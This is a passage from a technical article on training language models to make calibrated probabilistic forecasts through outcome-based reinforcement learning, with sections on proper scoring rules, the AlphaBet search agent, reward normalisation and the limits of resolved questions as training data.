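Both methods improved the Brier score and calibration. When the model was trained with ReMax on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions, its single forecasts had a Brier score of 0.199. Adding generated questions and combining seven forecasts improved the score to 0.190, but because both changed at once, the difference doesn't show how much the generated questions helped. The ReMax ensemble was significantly more accurate than o1, a leading model at the start of 2025, but the GRPO model's lead over o1 wasn't significant.

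The market was clearly better than all the models, but the models' forecasts may still have contained information that the price didn't reflect. To test this, Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one Yes share whenever a model's forecast was above the market price and one No share whenever it was below, with a cent added for costs. The ReMax ensemble made $52 on $433 of purchases, and o1 made $39. Nearly all the ensemble's profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

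The untrained model also made a profit in this simulation, so not all of the gain came from outcome training. Some of it may have come from outdated prices in markets with little trading, or from later news that the researchers' checks missed.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with the log score as the reward. They used 5,120 questions generated from news, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided each outcome from later articles. It was not given the forecasts, so its mistakes added noise but couldn't reward the forecaster for agreeing with it. The researchers sampled four rollouts per question and made one pass through the data, in 160 updates of 32 questions each.

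The tests used 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus and 500 generated ones, all with forecast dates from February 2025 onward. For comparison, the researchers took the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model and tested a Qwen model with seven times as many weights.

| Forecaster | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: Brier score | Generated: calibration error |
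|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model beat the larger one on every measure. Taking the median forecast made little difference, so random variation between forecasts wasn't the main problem. The gains on Metaculus questions show that the model hadn't just learned the style of generated questions.

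Much of the improvement could still have come from calibration alone. In Allan Murphy's breakdown of the Brier score, the penalty for miscalibration is at least the square of the calibration error, which for the untrained model on Metaculus is 0.218², or about 0.0475. Training improved the score by 0.068. Perfectly correcting the untrained model's probabilities would therefore have achieved at least about two-thirds of that gain, even if the model had no better idea of which events would happen. The same is true of the generated questions. The experiment didn't include a simple correction such as the Platt scaling that Dai and colleagues tested, so it doesn't show how much better the model became at judging which events would happen.

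### Training the search for evidence

In the Polymarket and *Future-as-Label* experiments, researchers collected the news before training began. The company Mantic did the same for a larger model. The reward therefore can't teach the model to find an important article that is missing from the prompt.

*AlphaBet*, released in October 2026 by researchers at Georgia Tech and Amazon, lets the model do its own searching during training. It uses GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion weights, 12 billion of them active at a time. On each forecast date, the model can search an archive of news published up to that day, read whole articles and run short Python programs, for example to project a trend. It then gives a probability for every possible answer.

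The questions come from Forecast-Dojo, the same collection used for the imitation training described earlier. For each question and date, the model produces 16 rollouts, and the reward is the negative Brier score minus small penalties for an invalid format. The update applies to everything the model wrote, including its search queries and code, but not to the text of the articles.

The model forecasts each event on several dates, typically about four. One outcome can train all of these forecasts without forcing them to be the same. A bill that passes in late March may have deserved 40% in January and 90% the week before the vote. Rollouts are compared only with others from the same date, so a January forecast isn't penalized for having less information than one from March. The 1,028 events gave 3,965 combinations of event and date, from August 2025 to February 2026. GLM-4.5-Air came out in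 July 2025, before any of these events.

#### The information gap and the reporting gap

A forecasting agent can do badly because it missed important evidence or because it drew the wrong probability from what it found. *AlphaBet* separates these two kinds of error. If the score is strictly proper and no later information leaks in, then

expected loss above the best possible = information gap + reporting gap

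The best possible forecast uses everything in the archive up to the forecast date. The information gap is the loss from using only what the agent found, even if it interprets that evidence perfectly. The reporting gap is the further loss from giving a probability other than the one that evidence supports.

Suppose an archive contains a report on a committee vote for each of many bills. Half of the reports imply a 90% chance that the bill will pass and half imply 30%. An agent that never finds the reports can't tell the bills apart, so its best forecast is 60%. With the Brier score, the information gap is

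0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09

If the agent says 75% instead of 60%, the reporting gap adds (0.75 − 0.6)² = 0.0225, for a total of 0.1125. Better calibration could remove only the 0.0225. The agent would have to find the reports to remove the other 0.09.

When the model is given a fixed set of articles, training can reduce only the reporting gap. When the model does its own searching, training can reduce both gaps, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will. A higher reward shows only that the sum of the two gaps has fallen.

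#### Results on new events

The tests used events from March to May 2026: 230 from Forecast-Dojo, most with several forecast dates, and 343 from FutureX, another forecasting benchmark. Many questions had more than two possible answers. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors over all the answers, so they are higher than those in the earlier tables.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | Forecast-Dojo: Brier score | FutureX: accuracy | FutureX: Brier score |
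|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every answer | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| GLM with Murphy's prompting method | 45.8% | 0.671 | 51.1% | 0.592 |
| GLM trained with fixed articles | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

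The untrained model often named the right answer, but on Forecast-Dojo its Brier score was only slightly better than giving every answer an equal chance. Training improved both its accuracy and its Brier score, bringing it close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a strong commercial model from early 2026. The market still did better on Forecast-Dojo, where AlphaBet's log score was on average 0.40 below the market's, compared with 0.73 below for the untrained model.

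A model trained without searching can forecast worse when it later has to find its own evidence. The model trained with fixed articles was trained on about 52,000 generated questions, using the method from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. When it had to search for evidence in the test, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo got worse. Part of the difference may come from the output format, because this model named one answer with a confidence level and the researchers divided the remaining probability equally among the other answers.

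#### Better evidence or better use of it?

To separate the two gaps, *AlphaBet* saved the articles that the untrained and trained agents had found for each forecast. It then had four models forecast from each set without any tools. The table gives Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo.

| Model making the forecast | Articles found by untrained GLM | Articles found by AlphaBet | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
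| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

All four models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles AlphaBet found. Claude and GPT-5.6 Terra had no part in the training, so the articles must have been more useful in general, not only to AlphaBet. Given the same articles, AlphaBet beat untrained GLM by about 0.06. Roughly four-fifths of the total improvement therefore came from using the evidence better and one-fifth from searching better.

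Even without articles, AlphaBet beat untrained GLM by 0.035, more than half its lead when both had the same articles. AlphaBet's score without articles, 0.765, was barely better than giving every answer an equal chance, and untrained GLM's was worse than that. Much of what AlphaBet learned may therefore have been to avoid confident guesses. But the articles improved its score more than they improved untrained GLM's, so it probably also became better at interpreting them.

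#### Several dates or one?

The researchers also trained a version on the same 1,028 events with only one forecast date per event, split evenly among early, middle and late dates. On Forecast-Dojo, its Brier score was 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the version trained with several dates per event. The difference was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the question closed, but 0.017 for those made in the last three days. On FutureX, the difference was 0.012.

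These results are a good reason to use several dates per event when resolved questions are scarce, but they don't show that following an event over time has any special benefit. The version with several dates had almost four times as many different combinations of question and evidence. Both versions used the same number of rollouts per training step, so the version with one date repeated each combination more often. A fairer test would compare training on several dates per event with training on 3,965 separate events, each with one date. Using separate events might work even better, since a single surprise affects every forecast on the same event.

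Another version of AlphaBet kept a notebook to carry its evidence and open questions from one date to the next. Human forecasters usually work this way, but the notebook gave slightly worse results on every measure (for example, a Brier score of 0.630 on Forecast-Dojo) and made each training step take about 2.3 times as long. The researchers think the results were worse because each reward applied only to that date's forecast. If a note from January improved the March forecast, the January rollout received no reward for it.

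Training the search also takes a lot of computing power. A run of 120 steps without the notebook took about 62 hours on 136 Nvidia H200 chips, while the May 2025 study used eight H100 chips for about three days.

Afifi and colleagues let the model search the live web during training, on a much smaller budget. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, in one pass over 2,113 Polymarket questions, with eight rollouts per question. Filters removed prediction markets and pages dated after the forecast date from the search results. On 265 later questions, calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast rose from 79% to almost 100%. Calibration error was measured only on submitted forecasts, so the before and after figures cover somewhat different sets of questions.

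Attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Afifi and colleagues see this as a sign of discipline, because the trained model repeated fewer failed searches. But the limit was three searches, so the model may simply have learned to stay within it. The study has no test like AlphaBet's exchange of articles, so it doesn't show whether the evidence improved.

The trained model had a Brier score of 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. The researchers made the questions hard by leaving out any with a market price below 10% or above 90%. Training improved the model's calibration on this set, but its forecasts were still slightly less accurate than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

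## Which reward makes a model report the probability it believes?

Most of the outcome training described so far used the Brier score or the log score as its reward. When developers train models to reason about mathematics or facts, they usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They could do the same with forecasts by rewarding a model whenever it picks the outcome that happens. The model might well get better at picking outcomes, but this reward would not encourage it to report the probability it believes.

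### Rewards for being right

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model answers Yes in a share s of its rollouts and No in the rest. With a right-or-wrong reward, the average reward is

0.7 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4 × s

If an event happens 70% of the time, a model that answers Yes 70% of the time earns an average reward of 0.58, while one that always answers Yes earns 0.70. Training therefore moves the model toward always answering Yes. Token probabilities and repeated sampling would then both give the event a probability of 100%.

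Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't help if the reward still depends only on whether the answer is right, because a right answer earns 1 whether the stated confidence is 55% or 99%. Training may even raise the stated confidence. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if right answers tend to come with higher stated confidence than wrong ones, high numbers become more likely on every question.

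For models that choose among listed options, *SanSi* (2026) fixes the problem by subtracting from an answer's reward the probability the model gave that answer. In the example, the average reward is then 0.7 − s for Yes and 0.3 − (1 − s), or s − 0.7, for No. If the model answers Yes 90% of the time (s = 0.9), Yes averages −0.2 and No averages 0.2, so training makes Yes less common. The two averages are equal only when s is 0.7.

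On average, this reward changes the model in the same direction as minimizing the Brier score would. Across three training runs in *SanSi*, calibration error was 0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for supervised training, and accuracy was about the same.

### Adding the Brier score to the reward

A reasoning model usually writes one answer and one number instead of choosing from a list. Damani and colleagues designed a reward for this case in July 2025. They kept the 1 for a right answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence q:

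- a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)²
- a wrong answer earns −q²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The average reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model doesn't have to give up accuracy to be calibrated. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

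The guarantee depends on both parts of the reward. Suppose a model is asked who will become finance minister. It can name a favorite with a 60% chance, an outsider with a 25% chance, or someone who died last year and so has no chance. The table gives the average reward for each answer when the model reports the probability it believes.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Correctness and Brier score | Brier score alone | Correctness and log score |
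|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite | 60% | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Outsider | 25% | 0.06 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Dead politician | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is the Brier score alone, a model's best strategy is to give an answer it knows is wrong, such as naming a dead politician as the winner of an upcoming election, and state 0% confidence in it. The confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the answer is useless. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could teach models to do this, particularly larger ones.

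Replacing the Brier score with the log score causes the same problem, even when a right answer earns 1. If the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more. A larger reward for correctness would lower that threshold but never remove it, because the log score has no lower limit. The guarantee also holds for other bounded proper scores, as long as the reward for correctness is large enough.

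For a yes-or-no forecasting question, the Brier score or the log score is enough without the correctness term, because the model can't swap the event for an easier one.

Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on a Qwen base model with 7 billion weights. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

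| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The scores in the second row are what a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. It would be wrong on 37% of questions, so its calibration error and Brier score would both be 0.37, and its AUC would be 0.50. The combined reward removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Its Brier score is less impressive, since a model with the same accuracy would score about 0.24 by always saying 62%.

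A developer can also keep the right-or-wrong reward and train a second model to judge the answers. This worked almost as well on these questions (third row), but it requires training and running two large models.

The results on mathematics were similar. Both rewards led to an accuracy of about 73%, but calibration error was 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.10 with the combined one.

Damani and colleagues also prompted the model trained on the combined reward to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which could have improved calibration by itself. When they gave the same instruction to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the model trained on the combined reward, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its average reply shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Most of the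 improvement therefore came from the reward, and a little more came from the analysis.

When a question has many possible outcomes, a single answer with one confidence level leaves out much of what a forecaster may know. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence level. The model earns 1 for each right answer, minus the average squared error of its confidence levels. When only one answer can be right, a further rule keeps the confidence levels from totaling more than 100%.

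On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, a model trained this way included the right answer among its three guesses 27% of the time, compared with 22% for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. On medical diagnosis, where several answers could be right, it found more correct answers per case (0.77 against 0.65), but its top answer was right less often (43% against 55%). Puri and colleagues didn't test forecasting, though the format would suit a question such as who will win a party leadership contest.

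Some newer rewards for confidence lack this kind of guarantee. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two that aren't proper. Ma and colleagues (2026) used the absolute gap between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Separation depends only on the order of the stated confidences, so a model could say 51% for right answers and 49% for wrong ones and receive the full reward.

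### Why a model may learn to answer "Unknown"

A reward can have the right optimum and still train a model badly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* found an example when it compared three rewards for training Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 open-ended forecasting questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. The model gave one answer and its confidence, and another language model checked whether the answer matched the true one.

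The first reward counted only accuracy. The paper calls the second "Brier score only", but its Brier score for open-ended answers is the same as the combined reward from Damani and colleagues. The third added another point for a right answer, so it counted accuracy twice.

The trained models were compared on 207 questions from *Guardian* articles published in July 2025. Rewarding accuracy alone led to such poor calibration that the model would have scored better by stating 0% confidence every time. The combined reward improved calibration and accuracy. Adding the extra point improved accuracy further and left the paper's Brier score about the same.

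The extra accuracy came from answering "Unknown" less often. The model gave that answer, with a confidence near zero, on about 40% of samples with the combined reward and about 4% with the extra point.

Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns exactly 0, because "Unknown" is never the right answer. A guess that has probability p of being right, and is given with confidence p, earns p² on average, which is more than 0 but very little on hard questions. If p is 5%, the average is 0.0025, and even a correct guess earns only 1 − 0.95², or about 0.1. Training therefore gives the model little incentive to look for a good guess and hardly reinforces the guesses that succeed.

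Overconfidence probably makes the problem worse. The average reward also equals q × (2p − q), so a guess beats "Unknown" only if the stated confidence q is less than twice the true chance p of being right. The table shows what happens when a guess has a 5% chance of being right.

| Reply | Combined reward | Combined reward plus another point for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown", 0% confidence | 0 | 0 |
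| Guess, 5% confidence | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| Guess, 25% confidence | −0.0375 | 0.0125 |

Under the combined reward, a model that hasn't yet learned how unsure it should be gets a higher reward by answering "Unknown" than by guessing. Once all its rollouts for a question end in "Unknown", they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing more from that question. With the extra point, guessing gets a higher reward than answering "Unknown" even while the model is still overconfident.

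The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest. The most likely answer is still the best one to give. For yes-or-no questions, where "Unknown" isn't an option, the researchers used the ordinary Brier score without an accuracy term.

### How dividing the rewards makes a model overconfident

Even a proper score can train a model to exaggerate if the training method rescales the rewards. The original version of GRPO divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to give easy and hard questions similar influence. In forecasting, this division also changes which probability earns the most reward.

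Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and three rollouts scored with the Brier reward give forecasts of 70%, 80% and 90%. The table shows each rollout's advantage if the event happens and if it doesn't, then its average over many such questions, before and after the division.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.043 | +0.157 | −0.003 | −0.81 |
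| 80% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.17 |
| 90% | +0.037 | −0.163 | −0.003 | +0.64 |

Without the division, the honest forecast of 80% does best. With it, 90% does best by a wide margin.

When the event happens, all three forecasts are fairly good, so their rewards are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The rewards are much further apart when it doesn't happen, with a standard deviation of 0.131. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the advantages by about 30 in the first case and about 8 in the second. As a result, the 90% forecast's loss when the event doesn't happen counts only about a quarter as much as it should, relative to its gain when the event happens.

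Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out the general effect for yes-or-no outcomes. Let σ₁ be the typical standard deviation of a group's rewards when the event happens and σ₀ the same when it doesn't. For large groups, the division has roughly the same effect as changing the odds of the event:

effective odds = true odds × (σ₀ ÷ σ₁)

The ratio is easy to find for the Brier score if the forecasts cluster tightly around some value m. Moving a forecast slightly changes the reward in proportion to 1 − m if the event happens and in proportion to m if it doesn't. The ratio of the standard deviations is therefore about m ÷ (1 − m), which gives

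effective odds = true odds × m ÷ (1 − m)

If the true probability is 0.8 and the forecasts are close to 0.8, the true odds are 4 and the ratio is also 4. The effective odds are then 16, or a probability of 16 ÷ 17, so a model that starts out perfectly calibrated on these questions is rewarded as if the true probability were about 0.94.

The error then grows with each step. Once the forecasts cluster around 0.94, the ratio is 16 and the effective odds are 64, or about 98.5%. The next step raises the effective odds to 256, and the target keeps moving toward 100%. The log score has the same ratio, so switching to it doesn't help.

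Bereket and Leskovec confirmed the effect in a simple simulation. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with a randomly chosen rate of Yes outcomes, and trained a minimal model to pick a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. With the division, the trained model picked 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category above 50%.

They then trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to predict, for real biology experiments, whether reducing the activity of a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The reward in both training experiments was the log score.

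| Training method | Simulation: calibration error | Simulation: AUC | Biology: calibration error | Biology: AUC | Biology: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

Two other common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and RLOO, don't divide by the standard deviation, and they did about as well as GRPO without that division. Accuracy was almost the same for every method because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The biology comparison may exaggerate the harm somewhat, because the researchers used the best version of each of the other models but a late version of the model trained with the division, from after its validation score had begun to fall.

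#### More than two outcomes

*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with any number of possible answers. If outcome k has a true probability q(k), and the rewards have a standard deviation of σ(k) when k happens, the effective target is

effective probability of k = [q(k) ÷ σ(k)] ÷ Σ [q(j) ÷ σ(j)]

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. (In practice, developers add a small constant to each σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The division is harmless only if σ is the same for every outcome. It makes forecasts too extreme whenever the likelier outcomes have the smaller standard deviations, as in the 80% example.

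It can also make forecasts too cautious. If an event has an 80% chance but the model's forecasts cluster around 30%, the formula for two outcomes gives a target of 63%. The target rises with the forecasts and eventually passes 80%.

The proof assumes that groups of rollouts are large and that all rollouts in a group have the same evidence. The same-evidence assumption fails when an agent does its own searching, because its rollouts find different articles. *AlphaBet* therefore tested the effect directly by training GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using the Brier score and the log score as rewards in separate runs. The table gives the results on Forecast-Dojo after 39 training steps, with the Brier score summed over all possible answers. The untrained model scored 0.731.

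| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log score | Unusable forecasts (of 3,188) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Yes | 0.763 | −2.01 | 121 |
| Brier score | No | 0.673 | −1.52 | 3 |
| Log score | Yes | 0.779 | −2.13 | 10 |
| Log score | No | 0.687 | −1.54 | 13 |

Training with the division made the model's Brier score worse. Unusable forecasts got the worst possible score, and they account for about half of the difference between the two models trained on the Brier score. The two models trained on the log score produced similar numbers of unusable forecasts, so comparing them is cleaner, and the difference between them was just as large.

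The researchers also compared each pair of models only on questions where both gave usable forecasts. The division still made the scores significantly worse, but accuracy didn't differ significantly. Most of the harm came from miscalibration, because the forecasts were too extreme, and little came from the models being worse at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

The theory, the simulation and both sets of training runs support leaving out the division when training a model to forecast.

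### Does it matter which proper score is the reward?

In theory, every strictly proper score should lead a model to the same honest forecast. But training stops long before a model is perfect, and the scores penalize the same mistake differently. If a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance but reports 1%, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.0081. Reporting 41% when it believes 50% worsens the score by the same amount. The expected log score worsens by 0.14 for the first mistake and 0.016 for the second, so the log score penalizes the mistake near 0% about nine times as heavily.

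In the August 2026 paper that contains the ceasefire question, Turtel and colleagues tested whether such differences matter by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with five strictly proper scores as rewards. Three were the Brier score, the log score and the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two came from the beta family, in which two parameters set how heavily errors count in each part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to errors around 12%. Beta(8,8) concentrates on errors around 50% and hardly distinguishes 1% from 10%.

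The rest of the training was the same. The model learned from 7,076 yes-or-no questions generated from news, with eight rollouts per question and 200 updates of 32 questions each. The researchers left out the division by the standard deviation. They also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because it would make the model balance forecast quality against staying close to its old behavior.

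They tested each version on 965 other questions and took five forecasts per question.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.0568 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.0434 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 363 |
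| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score significantly. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score and AUC, while training on the log score gave the best log score and the lowest calibration error. Always stating the base rate of 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204.

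As in *Future-as-Label*, better calibration accounts for much of the improvement. Correcting the untrained model's probabilities would by itself have improved its Brier score by at least about 0.012, more than half of the 0.021 gained by training with the best reward.

The Beta(8,8) score clearly did worst. This makes sense because most of the events didn't happen, so a good forecaster would often give low probabilities, and this score provides little training signal there. The model trained on it also wrote by far the longest replies, so more reasoning didn't make up for the weaker signal.

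The differences among the other four are small enough to be due to chance. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, and training involves randomness, such as which rollouts the model samples. Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and log training three times each to see how much the results varied.

| Average of three runs | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
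| Brier reward | 0.1662 | −0.524 | 0.0655 | 0.740 |
| Log reward | 0.1651 | −0.513 | 0.0426 | 0.740 |

The Brier reward lost its small lead in Brier score to the log reward, and its lead in AUC disappeared. The log reward still had lower calibration error on average, although its worst run (0.0632) had a higher error than the Brier reward's best run (0.0589).

#### Bias, information and noise

Two models can reach the same Brier score with different kinds of errors. To look for such differences, Turtel and colleagues used a method that Satopää and colleagues published in 2021, which splits forecasting performance into three parts:

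- Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low.
- Information is the part of the variation in the forecasts that is related to what happens.
- Noise is the rest of the variation, such as when a model says 20% in one rollout and 40% in the next after reading the same articles.

Nobody can observe these three parts directly, so the method estimates them from the forecasts and outcomes. It assumes that each forecast reflects a hidden signal with a normal distribution. The table shows how much each part contributed to the estimated improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's Brier score. A negative number means the part got worse.

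| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Reducing bias was the largest gain for four of the five rewards. For the fifth, Beta(8,8), it was roughly tied for the largest. The trained models gave many more low probabilities than the untrained one, so the bias was probably a tendency to overestimate the chance of Yes. Other forecasting tests have also found this tendency.

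The Brier and log rewards differed most in the other two parts, information and noise. Training on the Brier score added more information but left the forecasts noisier than training on the log score did. This contrast also appeared when the researchers analyzed the three repeated runs together, whereas the small differences in overall score did not. It may explain why the two rewards had the same average AUC in that analysis, since more information raises AUC and more noise lowers it.

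The contrast could matter in practice because averaging several forecasts removes noise but can't add information that none of them contains. When the researchers took the median of five forecasts per question, the Brier score improved from 0.1648 to 0.1610 for the model trained on the Brier reward, and from 0.1653 to 0.1627 for the model trained on the log reward. The Brier reward might therefore suit someone who can generate several forecasts per question, while the log reward might suit someone who will act on a single forecast. The evidence for choosing this way is still weak because the median results come from one run of each.

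Turtel and colleagues suggest combining models trained on different rewards, since their errors may partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

The comparison also used the same learning rate for every reward, although the log score's range, even after clipping, is almost seven times as wide as the Brier score's. A learning rate that suits one reward may be too high or too low for another. The company Mantic found that Brier rewards trained more stably than log rewards. Tuning the settings separately for each reward could change the ranking, as could using a different model or a set of questions with a different share of Yes outcomes.

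## What can go wrong with the questions used for training?

Even with the right reward, the training questions limit what a model can learn. An outcome is noisy evidence of an event's probability, questions with known answers are scarce, and many of them reveal the answer.

### What one outcome reveals

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. One forecaster says 60% and another says 70%. If the event happens, the 70% forecast gets the better Brier score (0.09 against 0.16). If it doesn't, the 60% forecast scores better (0.36 against 0.49). So on a single question, the less accurate forecaster has a 60% chance of getting the better score.

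Over many questions, the accurate forecaster's average lead is

0.4 × 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.01

The lead on each question is either +0.13 or −0.07, with a standard deviation of about 0.098. Averaging over n independent questions divides that by √n, so the expected lead reaches two standard errors when

n = (2 × 0.098 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 384

| Questions | Chance that the 70% forecaster scores better |
|---|---|
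| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 384 | 2% |

If the true chance is q and a forecast is off by d, detecting the error takes 16 × q(1 − q) ÷ d² questions. Detecting an error of 5 percentage points instead of 10 would take 1,536 questions.

A training run needs fewer questions of each kind to correct an error that affects many kinds. If a model is overconfident about everything, a few hundred mixed questions are enough to reveal it, but learning that one kind of event, such as the collapse of a coalition, has a 60% chance instead of 70% takes hundreds of similar events. This may partly explain why so much of the improvement in the outcome-training experiments came from better calibration.

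The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 384 questions are worth about 80, and no number of questions is worth more than 100. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* points out that many economic indicators rise and fall together, so a model trained on questions from a boom may do badly in a recession. Forecasting each event on several dates, as *AlphaBet* does, adds training examples but no new outcomes.

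*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of correlated outcomes with coins. A hidden toss decides whether every coin in a series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. Without knowing the result, the honest forecast for each coin is 50%. But if the hidden toss favors heads, a forecaster who always says two-thirds gets a better log score (−0.64 against −0.69), however long the series. Paleka and colleagues were concerned with forecasting contests, where this rewards reckless bets. Training has a similar problem, because all the questions come from the one history that happened. A model trained on thousands of questions about US policy in 2025 may learn the consequences of one election result as if they were general rules.

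Some recorded outcomes are wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and they cite an error rate of 1–5% for outcomes decided by a language model with web search. A proper score rewards the model for predicting the recorded outcome, even when it is wrong. If 3% of outcomes are recorded incorrectly, events with a 1% chance will be recorded as Yes 3.9% of the time, and the model will learn to forecast about 4%.

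Wrongly recorded outcomes matter most with the log score, which heavily penalizes confident forecasts that the record contradicts. Paleka and colleagues work out a case in which the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly. A forecaster who knows every true probability would get a better average log score by keeping forecasts between about 9% and 91% than by reporting the true probabilities.

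### Outcomes or crowd forecasts?

A developer can reduce the noise by training on crowd forecasts instead of outcomes. Xu and colleagues describe this choice as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance. An outcome is unbiased but gives little information about the probability. A market price is much less noisy, but thin trading or traders copying one another may bias it.

Levy used a simulation to test how much the noise harms training. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights solved school arithmetic problems whose answers were between 25 and 75, and each answer stood for an event's true probability. In one version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer. In another, Levy randomly replaced each answer with 100 or 0, so an answer of 60 had a 60% chance of becoming 100. This imitates forecasting, where the model learns only whether the event happened. A third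 version rewarded the model only for using the right format.

| Training signal | Share of answers exactly right |
|---|---|
| True probability | about 75% |
| Format only | about 67.5% |
| Random outcome | about 65% |

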